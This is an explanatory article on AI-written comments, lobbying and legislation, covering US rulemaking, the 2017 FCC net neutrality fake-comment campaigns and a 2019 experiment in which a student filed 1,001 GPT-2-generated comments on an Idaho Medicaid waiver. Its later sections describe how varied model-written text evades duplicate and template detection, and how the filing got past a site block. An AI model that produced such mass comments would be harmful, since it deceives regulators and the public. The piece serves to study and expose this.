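# AI-written public comments, lobbying materials and legislation

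## How comments, letters and draft laws reach government

AI-written political text is text that a language model writes wholly or mostly and that someone sends to a government or a government adopts as its own. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes new text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. People have used language models to write comments to US regulators, letters to state legislators, lobbying material and a city ordinance in Brazil, and officials at the US Department of Transportation have planned to draft federal regulations with one. Writing such a text with a model costs very little. Whether this also makes it cheaper to influence government depends on how officials treat the texts they receive, and regulators treat them quite differently from legislators.

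### Rulemaking, step by step

Congress often writes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to supply the detail in regulations, or rules, which carry the force of law. For most rules, the agency must use notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, which anyone can submit in writing, and answers the significant ones when it issues the final rule. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Carey, 2021), a briefing for Congress, describes this as the default process for creating, amending or repealing a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out the procedure and exempts rules on military and foreign affairs and on an agency's own organisation. An agency can also skip the procedure if it finds "good cause", such as an emergency.

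The rulemaking process starts with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires the notice to state the legal authority for the rule and either its terms or the subjects and issues involved. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), agencies usually also explain the problem, cite the data behind their solution and print the proposed text in full. If the rule has large economic effects or raises important policy issues, a White House office reviews it before publication and again before it becomes final.

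The comment period then opens, usually for 30 to 60 days, though a complex rule may get 180 days or more. The statute entitles "interested persons" to submit "written data, views, or arguments". Their comments go into the docket, the official file of the proceeding, which also holds the proposal and later the final rule. Most agencies keep their dockets on a shared website, Regulations.gov, but a few, such as the FCC, run their own systems.

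The statute requires only that the agency consider "the relevant matter presented" and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have interpreted this to mean that an agency must also show that it considered and answered any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *How to Participate in Federal Rulemaking* (2021), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, defines a significant comment as one that offers new information or analysis, or a reasoned argument for how and why the proposal should change. The "concise" statement has grown longer as a result of the courts' requirement. Final rules often run to hundreds of pages, as Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud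 on AI-in-Government Plans*.

After reading the comments, the agency can drop the proposal, adopt it, or change it. It can make small changes, or changes that follow logically from the issues already under discussion, directly in the final rule. For a major change, it may publish a supplemental proposal. The final rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

People harmed by the rule can then sue. A court may strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right, broke the required procedure, or acted in a way that was "arbitrary or capricious", which in practice means it failed to reason properly or to explain itself. Comments matter in court because of this last ground, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows.

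In 2022 EPA proposed a single plan to cut ozone-forming emissions in 23 states, most of which had submitted their own plans that EPA intended to reject. EPA based its demands on factories and power plants on the point beyond which more spending would improve downwind air very little, and it calculated that point on the assumption that every state would take part. Commenters, including the Portland Cement Association, wrote that the point might shift if some states dropped out, and that EPA would then have to redo its assessment. EPA issued the final rule without redoing the assessment and added a clause that kept the plan unchanged for whatever states remained. Meanwhile, courts blocked EPA's rejection of twelve state plans. In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend enforcement against the challengers while their case continued. It found that they would probably win because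 EPA had given "no reasoned response" to the commenters' concern, but this was not a final judgment.

### Why the count is not a vote

The Office of the Federal Register says the comment process is "not like a ballot initiative", and an agency may not base its rule on how many comments favour it and how many oppose it. The agency must reason from the whole record, which includes scientific data and expert opinion as well as the comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), both former federal officials who handled comments, make the narrower point in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider the number of comments.

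So repetition adds little legally. Jeff Ruch of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, writes in its *Public Comments How to Make Yours Count* about environmental reviews, where agencies have a similar duty to respond. He explains that an agency must address five issues if a single letter raises them, but only one if a hundred letters all raise the same issue. *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, an advice sheet for Regulations.gov users, says that one well-supported comment "is often more influential than a thousand form letters".

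People were already sending form letters in enormous numbers before language models existed. A form letter is a text that an organisation writes for its supporters to sign and send. A mass comment campaign is an organised effort that produces many comments with the same or similar wording. Mendelson (2012) reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service received about 670,000 comments, some 627,000 of them e-mails, when it considered listing the polar bear as a threatened species. The GW Regulatory Studies Center names Clean Water Action, Earthjustice and the Sierra Club among the sponsors of campaigns directed at EPA, and adds that groups such as the Farm Bureau can send mass e-mails too. The comments tend to be short, averaging 223 words according to Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, and mostly express support or opposition. Prasad contrasts them with a consumer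 group's 16 pages of data, analysis and specific recommendations on EPA's Clean Power Plan.

The volume of comments can still matter. Nina Mendelson, the law professor who collected the polar bear figures, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* that the statute lists "views" alongside data and arguments, and that many rules depend on value judgments that data cannot settle, such as how to weigh scenery against mining on public land. She says nobody proposes to treat rulemaking as a plebiscite, but a flood of comments can alert an agency to a misunderstanding or to resistance it had not noticed. Her example of a misunderstanding is a Clinton-era rule on switches for turning off car airbags. Many individuals wrote in to demand the freedom to deactivate them, largely out of unfounded fears. In response, the Department of Transportation convened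 focus groups, concluded that people needed better information, and chose a public information campaign over a general permission to turn airbags off.

How much weight, if any, an agency should give to numbers is a question the Administrative Conference expressly left open in 2021. (In October 2026 it opened a new study of how agencies process comments, as the National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input* (2026) reports.)

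Mass comment campaigns may also influence rules through Congress, regardless of how the agency views the letters. Judge-Lord finds in *Chapter 5 Conclusion* that the scale of a pressure campaign correlates strongly with the involvement of members of Congress in the rule, and that coalitions with more members of Congress on their side are more likely to win. The campaigns may not cause this involvement, though, because a controversial rule would attract both letters and politicians.

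### Letters to legislators, and the people who draft

A legislator's office has no docket and no legal duty to answer an argument. Staff generally sort the mail by subject and position, check whether the writer lives in the district, send a prepared reply and pass a tally to the legislator. The count matters here because it is some evidence of what voters want, or at least of what the voters who write want. Staff also recognise form letters. Identical messages show that an organisation asked its supporters to click a button, while a letter in the writer's own words, with a detail about the local school or the family business, suggests that the writer made an effort. Part of the letter's influence comes from that effort, so a machine that can imitate it matters more here than in rulemaking.

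Lobbyists, who are paid by companies and advocacy groups to influence officials, write for the same offices but in other forms. In a position letter, an organisation states whether it supports a bill and why. A bill summary condenses a long text to a page or two for staff who have many other bills to follow. The most ambitious documents are amendments or whole bills, drafted in legal language that a legislator can introduce unchanged.

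Legislators seldom write their own bills. Congress and the state legislatures employ professional drafters, mostly lawyers, who turn a member's idea into statutory text and check it against existing law. Much of the source material comes from agencies, interest groups or another state's statute. The city attorney or the council's legal staff usually drafts city ordinances, and an agency's own legal and policy experts usually draft its federal regulations. Officials rarely write the texts they put their names to, but they are still responsible for them.

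### Who wrote it, who signed it, who believes it

Accounts of the AI cases tend to conflate three questions: who or what wrote the text, whose name is on it, and whether that person holds the view it expresses.

A fake comment is one that somebody files under an invented name, or under a real person's name without consent, whether or not AI wrote it. Suppose the Department of Transportation proposes longer rest breaks for truck drivers. Ray, a retired driver who supports the rule, gives a language model a few rough notes, including some about the night he fell asleep at the wheel, and asks for a one-page comment. He deletes a sentence that isn't true and files the comment under his own name. His comment is sincere, although AI wrote it. A consultant for a haulage company writes a comment against the rule without using AI, and files it under the name of Ray's neighbour Dana, which he found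 on a marketing list. That comment is fake because Dana, who has never heard of the rule, didn't consent to it.

The comment would still be fake even if Dana agreed with the consultant, because she never consented to it. If he had paid her twenty dollars to sign it, her signature would be genuine, but the comment might not express her view.

That last variant is close to astroturfing, which means making a paid or centrally run campaign look like independent public support. An open form-letter drive differs because the people who sign generally agree with what they sign. Mendelson argues that an individual's use of a group's language is no reason to dismiss a comment that conveys the individual's own views, since companies spend heavily to have professionals draft theirs. The campaign group Free Press similarly asked agencies, in the 2021 statement *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal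 Agencies Not to Silence Public*, not to lump comments from the public together with those the broadband industry had paid for to create the appearance of opposition to net neutrality rules.

The Administrative Conference similarly distinguishes mass comments, computer-generated comments (software produced the content) and falsely attributed comments (the person named did not submit them). It warns that one docket can contain all three, as the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket did. None of these categories covers whether the signer believes the comment, which is hard to find out without asking. A false name is easier to deal with once the victim notices, and the Conference recommends that agencies let people disown comments that carry their names. It also says that agencies may struggle to tell computer-generated comments from human ones.

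*Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), the report behind those recommendations, notes that computer-generated comments may raise legal issues because the statute gives the right to comment to "interested persons". Ray's comment should meet this requirement, since an interested person directed, read and signed it. The case would be much harder for a program that composed and filed comments without anyone directing or reading any particular one.

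### Templates and language models

Software could produce varied letters long before language models existed. The old method uses a template, a fixed letter with slots, and fills each slot from a list of interchangeable phrases. One copy opens with "I strongly oppose" and another with "I am firmly against". Ten slots with five phrases each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, different letters. But every letter makes the same points in the same order, because a person wrote the structure and all the phrases in advance, and anyone who compares a few dozen can see the pattern. Some agencies use software that groups identical or substantively identical comments, and template letters share a lot of text that it can match.

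A language model generates a letter piece by piece instead of filling in slots in a stored one. During training, the program adjusts a very large set of numbers until it predicts well which fragment of text comes next. To write, it computes how likely each possible fragment is, given the prompt and the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Since the pick usually involves some chance, the same prompt can produce letters with different openings, order and arguments. The prompt can also include material that no template anticipated, such as the text of the proposed rule or Ray's night outside Toledo. The same process will also produce a plausible account of a night on the road for a driver who never had one.

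## The fake comments on net neutrality in 2017

Flooding a docket with fake comments did not require a language model in 2017. That year the FCC asked the public about a plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in a May 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments on the Year of Vote*.

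Her office traced most of the fakes to two sources on opposite sides of the issue. The broadband industry paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million comments for repeal, in the names of real people who had not agreed to them. A 19-year-old college student filed about 7.7 million against repeal, under invented names. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) adds that another 1.6 million against repeal, also under fake names, came from a source the office had not found. By this count, more of the fakes opposed repeal (about 9.3 million) than supported it.

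### The docket

Industry and consumer groups had both run comment drives when the FCC considered the same question in 2014, and nearly four million comments came in, according to *The New Way To Hack Democracy*, a 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation. The commissioners adopted strong rules by three votes to two, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against. In spring 2017, after Donald Trump won the presidency, his choice as FCC chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed repealing them. The comedian John Oliver urged his television audience to comment, as he had in 2014. The FCC expected a large number of comments and let organisations upload many thousands in one file.

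Totals for the docket run from about 22 million to almost 25 million, partly because people counted different things. Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor (2017) counted 21.7 million in a Pew Research Center study, *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*. They included only online comments from the official period, 27 April to 30 August, and removed entries with duplicate ID numbers. The FCC's system kept accepting comments after the deadline, so later downloads tend to be larger. Handan-Nader (2022) worked with nearly 24 million in *Do fake online comments pose a threat to regulatory policymaking?* The law professor Michael Herz gives almost 25 million in *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*.

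### How the industry campaign worked

Broadband for America, an industry-funded non-profit, spent $4.2 million on the campaign, or about 50 cents a comment. Three of the largest US providers, with more than 65 million subscribers among them, also backed it, according to MediaPost's *Broadband Industry Financed Phony Comments*. James did not name them.

According to passages of James's report quoted by Law&Crime, the group believed that public support, together with press work and filings by friendly economists, would give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. One industry executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote in an email that Pai should be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position". So the people who paid for the comments valued the number of comments, even though an agency may not treat it as a vote.

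To get the names, the campaign turned to lead-generation firms, which collect people's contact details and sell them to other businesses. Most of the names were supposed to come through co-registration, in which a website offers visitors a reward for personal information. The rewards in this case ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of "male enhancement" products. Next to the offer was an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality. If a visitor accepted, the firm was supposed to record her consent and pass on her details, and the campaign would file a comment in her name. Co-registration accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the industry's fake comments. The rest were supposed to come from advertisements on other websites.

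The firms mostly did not ask people. They copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to join, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports. Even if every firm had followed this procedure honestly, the answers would have been rather weak evidence of public opinion, since a person who wants a cheap film may click past a political question without thinking much about it.

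The firm that was supposed to run the advertisements claimed that the ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but none of these people had agreed to. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* identifies the firm as LCX Digital, a small Californian company, and quotes James's finding that it took about 1.4 million of the names from records that hackers had stolen and someone had posted online in 2016. It took most of the others, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for comments in a different FCC proceeding.

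Reporters had already worked much of this out from public data. In 2019 BuzzFeed News reported that Broadband for America had hired the political strategist Ralph Reed, who hired a consultancy called Media Bridge, which in turn hired LCX. Media Bridge's founder had uploaded one group of 1.9 million comments under his own work email address. The reporters checked large samples of the commenters' email addresses against a site that lists known data breaches, and found 94 per cent of them in a single breach. No other large uploader's list overlapped with that breach by more than half. One commenter was listed as "Luke Skywalker" of Marietta, Georgia, with a street address that exactly matched the one in the stolen file. Of about 100,000 names from the older proceeding, which concerned cable set-top boxes, 99.9 per cent reappeared a year later, with the same addresses, on comments about net neutrality.

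Media Bridge denied fraud. It argued that a high match rate was a sign of valid data, since most Americans appear in some breached database, and that every campaign attracts a few joke names. The first point might explain a high overlap with breaches in general, but not why this list overlapped with one particular breach so much more than anyone else's did. Reed's lawyer wrote that Reed's company had told its contractors to verify people's identities, and that the contractors had assured the company they did.

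James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. It did find that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's involvement. A strategist, a consultancy and an advertising firm stood between the companies and the supposed supporters, so nobody at the top had to check whether those supporters existed. TidBITS's *Broadband Companies Faked 8.5 Million FCC Net Neutrality Comments* (2021) is less charitable, saying that the companies had insulated themselves from the firms that carried out the fraud.

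### The student

The student used automated software, rather than contractors, to file the comments, and combined a website that generates fake names with a disposable email service, according to TidBITS. BuzzFeed News describes nearly eight million identical one-sentence comments with email addresses from FakeMailGenerator.com, many of which paired plausible names with street-and-city combinations that don't exist.

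The two operations produced roughly equal numbers of fake comments but did rather different harm. The student invented commenters, while the industry campaign attributed opinions to real people, some of whom held the opposite view and some of whom were dead. Sarah Reeves of Oregon, who supported net neutrality, found a comment against it in her own name and another in the name of her mother, who had died more than a year before it was filed.

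### How analysts spotted the fakes

Analysts looked for evidence that one author had written many comments and that the people named on them had not sent them. A shared author didn't prove that the named people hadn't sent the comments, but it often helped analysts decide which ones to check.

Repeated wording was the easiest sign of fake comments to find, though form letters can also be sincere. Hitlin and colleagues scored the similarity of each pair of texts from 0 to 1 and counted 0.95 or higher as a match. By that standard, only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 per cent of the docket. The most common text, with 2.8 million copies, came from a form on battleforthenet.com, a campaign site that supported the rules.

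The timestamps were similarly ambiguous. On 19 July the FCC received 475,482 comments in one second, nearly all of them variations on the battleforthenet.com text. Software must have submitted the batch, but an organisation that had spent weeks collecting real signatures could have submitted them the same way. Hitlin and colleagues say there is nothing inherently wrong with bulk filing.

The industry side also disguised part of its mass mailing by using a program to swap phrases in a template. One comment in the docket called "Obama's policy to take over the web" a "betrayal of net neutrality", while another called "the previous administration's policy to control the Internet" a "betrayal of the open Internet". The Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014* notes that such substitutions made form letters harder to identify than in 2014, when most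 used fixed texts.

Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found the largest set of these fake comments and explained his method in HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017). He first merged exact duplicates, which reduced more than 22 million comments to just under three million distinct texts. He then converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and ran a program that found nearly 150 clusters. In the largest cluster for repeal, every text was different, but they all made the same argument in the same stilted tone. When Kao lined up the sentences, he could see which phrases had been swapped at each position. This one template had produced 1.3 million comments. Ordinary text matching would probably have missed many of them, because two comments from the same template could have very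 few words in common.

A template doesn't prove that a comment is fake. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) notes that a real person might have picked the phrases and signed the result. BuzzFeed News provided the missing evidence of fakery when it found Kao's template among Media Bridge's uploads, attached to the names from the data breach.

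The project Truth in Public Comments emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters to ask whether they had submitted the comment filed under their address. Among those who answered about a comment for repeal, 88 per cent said no, compared with 4 per cent of those who answered about a comment against it. Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said* (2017) concluded that nearly all the comments in favour of the rules were real. James's later findings contradict this, probably because of the survey's design. People who had been impersonated could reply that they hadn't written to the FCC, but the student's commenters didn't exist, and their disposable mailboxes would have been long gone.

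### What varied text would have hidden

Schneier (2021), in *AIs and Fake Comments*, writes that people detected the 2017 operation because it was relatively crude, and warns that AI can produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. He is right about the wording. If the student had used a language model to write a different comment for each invented name, the nearly eight million identical sentences would have disappeared, along with the easiest way to group the comments. Kao's method would also have had more trouble, because it worked by

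 detecting the meaning that the template kept fixed while the words changed. Comments from a language model need not share a meaning, so they would have scattered among the genuine ones.

Other signs would have exposed the comments however well they were written: the student's email domains, the 94 per cent overlap with one data breach, the upload records with Media Bridge's address on them, and the complaints from widows and daughters. Annie Reeves was dead when a comment was filed in her name, which would have been evidence of fraud even if a language model had written a far more convincing one.

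Still, analysts have to know which comments to check. Kao's cluster gave BuzzFeed News a suspicious batch to investigate. BuzzFeed News asked the FCC for the server logs behind those comments, but the FCC refused. Bulk-upload records, which the freelance journalist Jason Prechtel had first obtained, then led the reporters to Media Bridge. If the comments had varied in wording and been filed one at a time from ordinary-looking email accounts, the reporters would have had neither the cluster nor the bulk-upload records to follow. They might have had only scattered complaints from the few people who happened to search for their own names.

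### Penalties, and the firms' other campaigns

Three lead-generation firms settled with James's office in May 2021. Fluent agreed to pay $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence $550,000 and React2Media $150,000, and all three had to reform how they run advocacy campaigns. Together they were responsible for about 5.4 million comments, "all or nearly all" of which the office considered fraudulent. Fluent said the settlement covered "legacy practices" from before late 2018 and would have little effect on how it served its clients, according to *US broadband industry funded fake net neutrality comments*.

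In May 2023 three more firms, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000 to New York and other states, according to the Associated Press' *3 companies to pay $615,000 in NY attorney general investigation*. Good Jobs First's penalty database lists LCX's share as $400,000. Techdirt's *NY AG Doles Out Wrist Slap Fine to Companies* (2023) criticized this as far too little. The contractors, rather than the broadband companies, paid the two rounds of penalties, which total about $5 million, a little more than the campaign's budget.

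The three firms that settled in 2021 had also worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. James's office found that this work helped generate over a million comments to agencies, including the EPA, and more than 3.5 million digital signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and other officials. Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC's Net Neutrality* (2021) says Fluent and React2Media used the same fraudulent methods in some of these campaigns.

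LCX's business also reached state legislatures, where staff do count letters, unlike in rulemaking. In February 2018, members of the South Carolina legislature received many emails about the sale of a power company. The House majority leader, Gary Simrill, noticed a form letter from a close friend. When he clicked to reply, he didn't recognise the email address, so he phoned the friend, who had not sent it. None of Simrill's Republican colleagues could find a constituent who had written. The industry group behind the letters reviewed its data, found "discrepancies" and stopped soliciting letters this way for the time being. A source told BuzzFeed News that the group had hired Media Bridge, which had brought in LCX.

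In Texas a year earlier, more than 17,000 letters had urged legislators to subsidise private schooling and homeschooling. One representative received a letter in the name of his predecessor, a known opponent of school vouchers, who said it was fake. The representative phoned dozens of the other supposed writers, and none remembered sending anything. LCX had supplied the names. It defended its work, and a criminal investigation ended without public findings, but the company's own records showed Texans signing as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m.

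In both cases, a legislator discovered the deception by phoning supposed senders. That check works however well a letter is written, and a legislator with a few hundred letters can try it on a sample. The FCC, by contrast, had 22 million comments and did not know the people who had supposedly sent them.

### What the FCC did with the comments

The FCC did little to keep the fakes out. Its filing form was supposed to confirm email addresses, but Hitlin and colleagues could establish that it had done so for only 3 per cent of comments. The address example@example.com appears on 7,513 comments. When people complained that someone had impersonated them, the FCC invited them to file a statement saying so in the public record. Sarah Reeves and her sister could not find a way to have the comment in their mother's name taken down.

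The problem was publicly known before the vote. Soon after the docket opened, reporters found people who denied writing the comments filed under their names. In November 2017 James's predecessor, Eric Schneiderman, said publicly that he had been investigating for six months and that the FCC had given his office no substantive answers. Several members of Congress and state attorneys general asked for a delay. The commissioners still repealed the rules on 14 December by three votes to two, again along party lines.

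In one sentence of its final order, the FCC rejected calls to delay the repeal over "non-substantive comments" filed under false names, saying it had not relied on them. Decker quotes the sentence in *FCC says fake comments won't delay its net neutrality repeal*. GAO, Congress's audit office, recorded a fuller explanation, which was that the FCC had concentrated on substantive comments about law and policy and had not relied on those without substance or on the thousands of identical or nearly identical ones.

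### Whether the fakes changed the outcome

The fake comments probably didn't change the vote. The commissioners split by party in both 2015 and 2017, and an election had reversed the majority in between. Pai had opposed the rules before anyone filed a comment on his proposal. No evidence has emerged that any commissioner changed sides because of the number of comments.

The FCC had an obvious interest in saying that the fakes were irrelevant, so independent evidence is useful. Handan-Nader used a search algorithm and a neural language model to find comments in the docket with relevant information, and compared them with the comments cited in the final order. Fakes outnumbered other comments three to one, but the regulators still cited much of the relevant information because they got it through interest groups, as they long had. Handan-Nader concludes that the fakes did not stop the FCC from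 finding specialised information, but may have distorted the information it got from mass campaigns about how many people cared and on which side.

Herz thinks the outrage over the case came from mistaking comments for votes. In his view, an agency that judges comments by their content loses little when someone submits a worthless one under a stolen name. He compares fake comments to pink eye, which looks terrible but isn't very serious. His argument is a good one for the fakes of 2017, which contained almost nothing an agency could use. But it depends on useful comments being hard to fake. Herz acknowledges that a comment with invented data could look useful until somebody checked it, and a language model can write such comments for very little money.

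The numbers may have mattered more outside the FCC, as political cover. Broadband for America commissioned a study which claimed that 69.9 per cent of the comments favoured repeal, excluding fake and unverifiable foreign ones. Morning Consult's *Bots Lose, Real Americans Win With the Internet Policy Debate*, an opinion piece, used the figure to argue that real Americans wanted the rules gone. Kao, who discloses that he had once clerked for an FCC commissioner who championed the rules, removed duplicates and clusters and had fewer than 800,000 comments left. In a random sample of 1,000 of these, he found only three that clearly supported repeal. People who write their own comments to the FCC are an unusual group, so this doesn't show that 99.7 per cent of Americans wanted to keep the rules. But Kao also counted roughly 8.6 million comments for repeal among the largest campaigns, and James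 later attributed about 8.5 million fakes to the industry. The two counts used different methods, so the difference between them is uncertain, but if both are even roughly right, there was very little genuine mass support for repeal in the docket.

If the FCC had decided by counting only genuine comments, it would have kept the net neutrality rules. Instead, it repealed them on other grounds and set aside the mass comments on both sides. This made the fake comments legally harmless, but it also meant that the FCC disregarded sincere form letters.

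## A test of model-written comments on a federal website in 2019

In October 2019 Max Weiss, a final-year student at Harvard, had a language model write comments on a proposal to change Medicaid in Idaho, and filed 1,001 of them on a federal website. They made up 55.3 per cent of the comments the government received on the proposal. He withdrew them after the comment period ended, and described the experiment in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, which the journal Technology Science published that December. The paper seems to be the first published demonstration that comments written by a language model, each worded differently, could get into a federal docket.

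Weiss had worked the previous summer for Medicaid advocates, who spent a lot of time collecting good comments from the public. He realised that a program could produce comments in bulk, as he explained in the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020). He had learned to code from personal projects, summer jobs and one class, and called himself "a very novice coder".

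### The Idaho proposal

The states and the federal government together pay for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. A state that wants to depart from the federal rules must ask the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for a waiver. Idaho applied for one so that it could require some people on Medicaid to report that they were working or doing something similar. In a letter of 3 October 2019, CMS told the state that its application was complete and would go online for 30 days of public comment.

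CMS was judging a state's application rather than proposing a rule, so this was not notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, CMS will consider every comment it receives by the deadline but will not reply in writing. Weiss cites rulemaking cases when he warns that floods of relevant comments would add to agencies' legal workload, so his warning fits rulemaking dockets better than the one he tested. Comments on waivers can still matter in court. Weiss reports that judges had blocked similar work requirements in Kentucky, Arkansas and New Hampshire after officials failed to consider comments showing that the plans would undermine Medicaid's purpose.

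### How Weiss made the comments

Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. This version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version had 1.5 billion, but OpenAI released it three days after the Idaho comment period closed. GPT-2 could continue a piece of text but was poor at following instructions, so Weiss could not rely on asking it for a comment about Idaho. Instead he fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller set of texts so that it would imitate them.

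He collected those texts by downloading 18,896 comments that people had sent CMS about earlier waivers with similar work requirements in 17 states. He removed duplicates and split form letters into sentences so that the model would not learn to reproduce them whole. He also replaced the names of all states with Idaho, major cities with Boise, and governors with Brad Little. This left him with 23,472 pieces of text.

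The fine-tuned model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 he thought most coherent and relevant. He argues that software could have done this sorting, but he didn't try it.

Weiss puts the cost at less than $100, or under ten cents a comment, excluding the reader test described below. The broadband industry had paid about 50 cents a comment in 2017, though that price included names as well as text. Weiss's figure also leaves out his own time. Even at ten seconds for each comment he read, the reading alone would have taken nearly six hours.

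The opinions in the model's output came from the comments it imitated. The largest share of the output opposed the waiver, while some supported it or took no side. The opposing comments said that sick people would lose their insurance, that paperwork would cause problems for people who were following the rules, and that the state would pay for a new bureaucracy that didn't help anyone find a job. Some of these points resembled arguments that had already persuaded judges to block work requirements elsewhere.

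That made them seem more useful to an agency than the fake comments on net neutrality. But the model had taken its arguments from comments that CMS already had on file, so a thousand fluent versions of a known objection would have added very little to what CMS knew about Idaho.

The personal stories were new and false. One comment, from a social worker who did not exist, began "I have been a social worker for over 35 years in ID" and went on to describe families with no transport, computers or phones. A reader at CMS might reasonably have given weight to 35 years of experience, and could not have checked it from the text. But not all the stories were coherent. In another comment that Weiss had selected, the writer's daughter "was laid off from her job one week after her termination".

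### Filing and withdrawal

A program filed the comments between 26 and 30 October. The site had almost none of the usual defences against automated use, such as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from Weiss's computer, and he sent the other 104 by a different route. He couldn't tell whether CMS or an outside company that helped run the site had blocked it. The traffic from one machine probably triggered the block, since he reports no sign that anyone doubted the comments themselves.

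He had planned for the withdrawal from the start. Each comment ended with one of ten three-character tags, and he recorded the number and time the site assigned to it. On Monday 4 November, the first working day after the comment period closed, he told CMS what he had done and formally withdrew all 1,001 of his comments. He sent a list of them and a second list of the 809 others so that staff could separate the two. By his account, CMS was supportive.

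His comments were a majority because the docket was small. He stopped at about a thousand to avoid overwhelming the site, and only 809 other comments came in. In the FCC's 2017 docket, a thousand comments would have been about one in 22,000. Model-written comments can much more easily outnumber the others in a small proceeding on a subject that few people follow.

### What had changed since 2017

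Analysts of the 2017 docket had relied largely on finding repeated wording or a shared template. Weiss's comments were all different and did not share a single template, so a search for copies would have caught few or none of them.

Weiss did not run such a search, and his comments were less independent of one another than they looked. Two of those he prints open with the same sentence, which begins "I am writing to you with regard to Idaho's proposed Medicaid waiver". It probably came from a form letter that he had cut up for the training text. Software that matched single sentences rather than whole comments might have linked some of his comments. But it would also have linked them to comments from real people who had used the same form letter, and the docket probably contained some. A few of the comments Weiss counted as human still contained the words "[Insert Comment Here]".

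In *Investigation Plan*, Weiss also proposed a study that would compare suspicious comments with older public comments from which a model might have learned. This method might work on a model fine-tuned on one narrow collection of comments, but it would be much less useful for a model that could write about Medicaid without that fine-tuning.

The Idaho comments also lacked the names and email addresses that had helped to expose the 2017 campaigns. Weiss says his program filled in only the comment box, so he didn't have to steal or invent a name. The main remaining clues were the timing of the comments and the origin of the connections.

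### The reader test

Weiss then tested whether people could tell the model's comments from the others. He recruited readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each reader first had to label six comments as "bot" or "human". Three of the six were obviously incoherent comments from the model. Of the 198 people who finished the survey, 108 labeled at least five of the six correctly, and Weiss counted only their answers.

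Each of the 108 readers then judged 20 more comments, drawn at random from a pool of 50 written by the model and 50 from the rest of the docket. Readers earned a dollar, and another dollar if they judged at least 20 of all 26 comments correctly, which two of them did.

On average, readers were right 49.63 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 47.68 to 51.58), compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The paper's abstract applies this figure to the model's comments alone, but the results make clear that it covers both kinds. Readers correctly labelled 31.11 per cent of the model's comments as the work of a bot and 66.67 per cent of the human comments as human.

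Readers answered "human" for about 69 per cent of the model's comments and 67 per cent of the human ones, so their answers gave almost no information about whether a person or the model had written a comment. They were right more often about the human comments only because they usually answered "human".

When readers did suspect a bot, they often seem to have been reacting to carelessness. They mistook human comments for machine-written ones when the comments contained misspellings, stray brackets, capital letters or "Medicare" where the writer meant Medicaid. Fewer than half recognised that a person had written "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL." But no reader who saw the model's comment from a supposed "physician and health educator" identified it as machine-written, even though its last sentence becomes muddled halfway through.

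It is hard to say how well agency staff would have done. The readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment and presumably knew little about Idaho's Medicaid programme. Staff know the subject, can take longer, and see the comments together in the order they arrived. But nobody would have warned them that half the comments might come from a bot. (Researchers later tried model-written letters on real legislators' offices.) The test also used only comments that Weiss had selected, so it doesn't measure how convincing GPT-2's unedited output was.

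All the comments in the test were under 500 characters, or about 80 words. Weiss kept the model's comments short because a longer text gave it more chances to repeat itself or stop making sense. His result therefore doesn't extend to the long comments, full of data and analysis, that carry the most legal weight. The need to keep comments short was largely due to the limitations of GPT-2 in 2019. Current models are far stronger and can write many pages of coherent argument from a short prompt and the text of a proposal, without fine-tuning.

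### The response, and the missing decision

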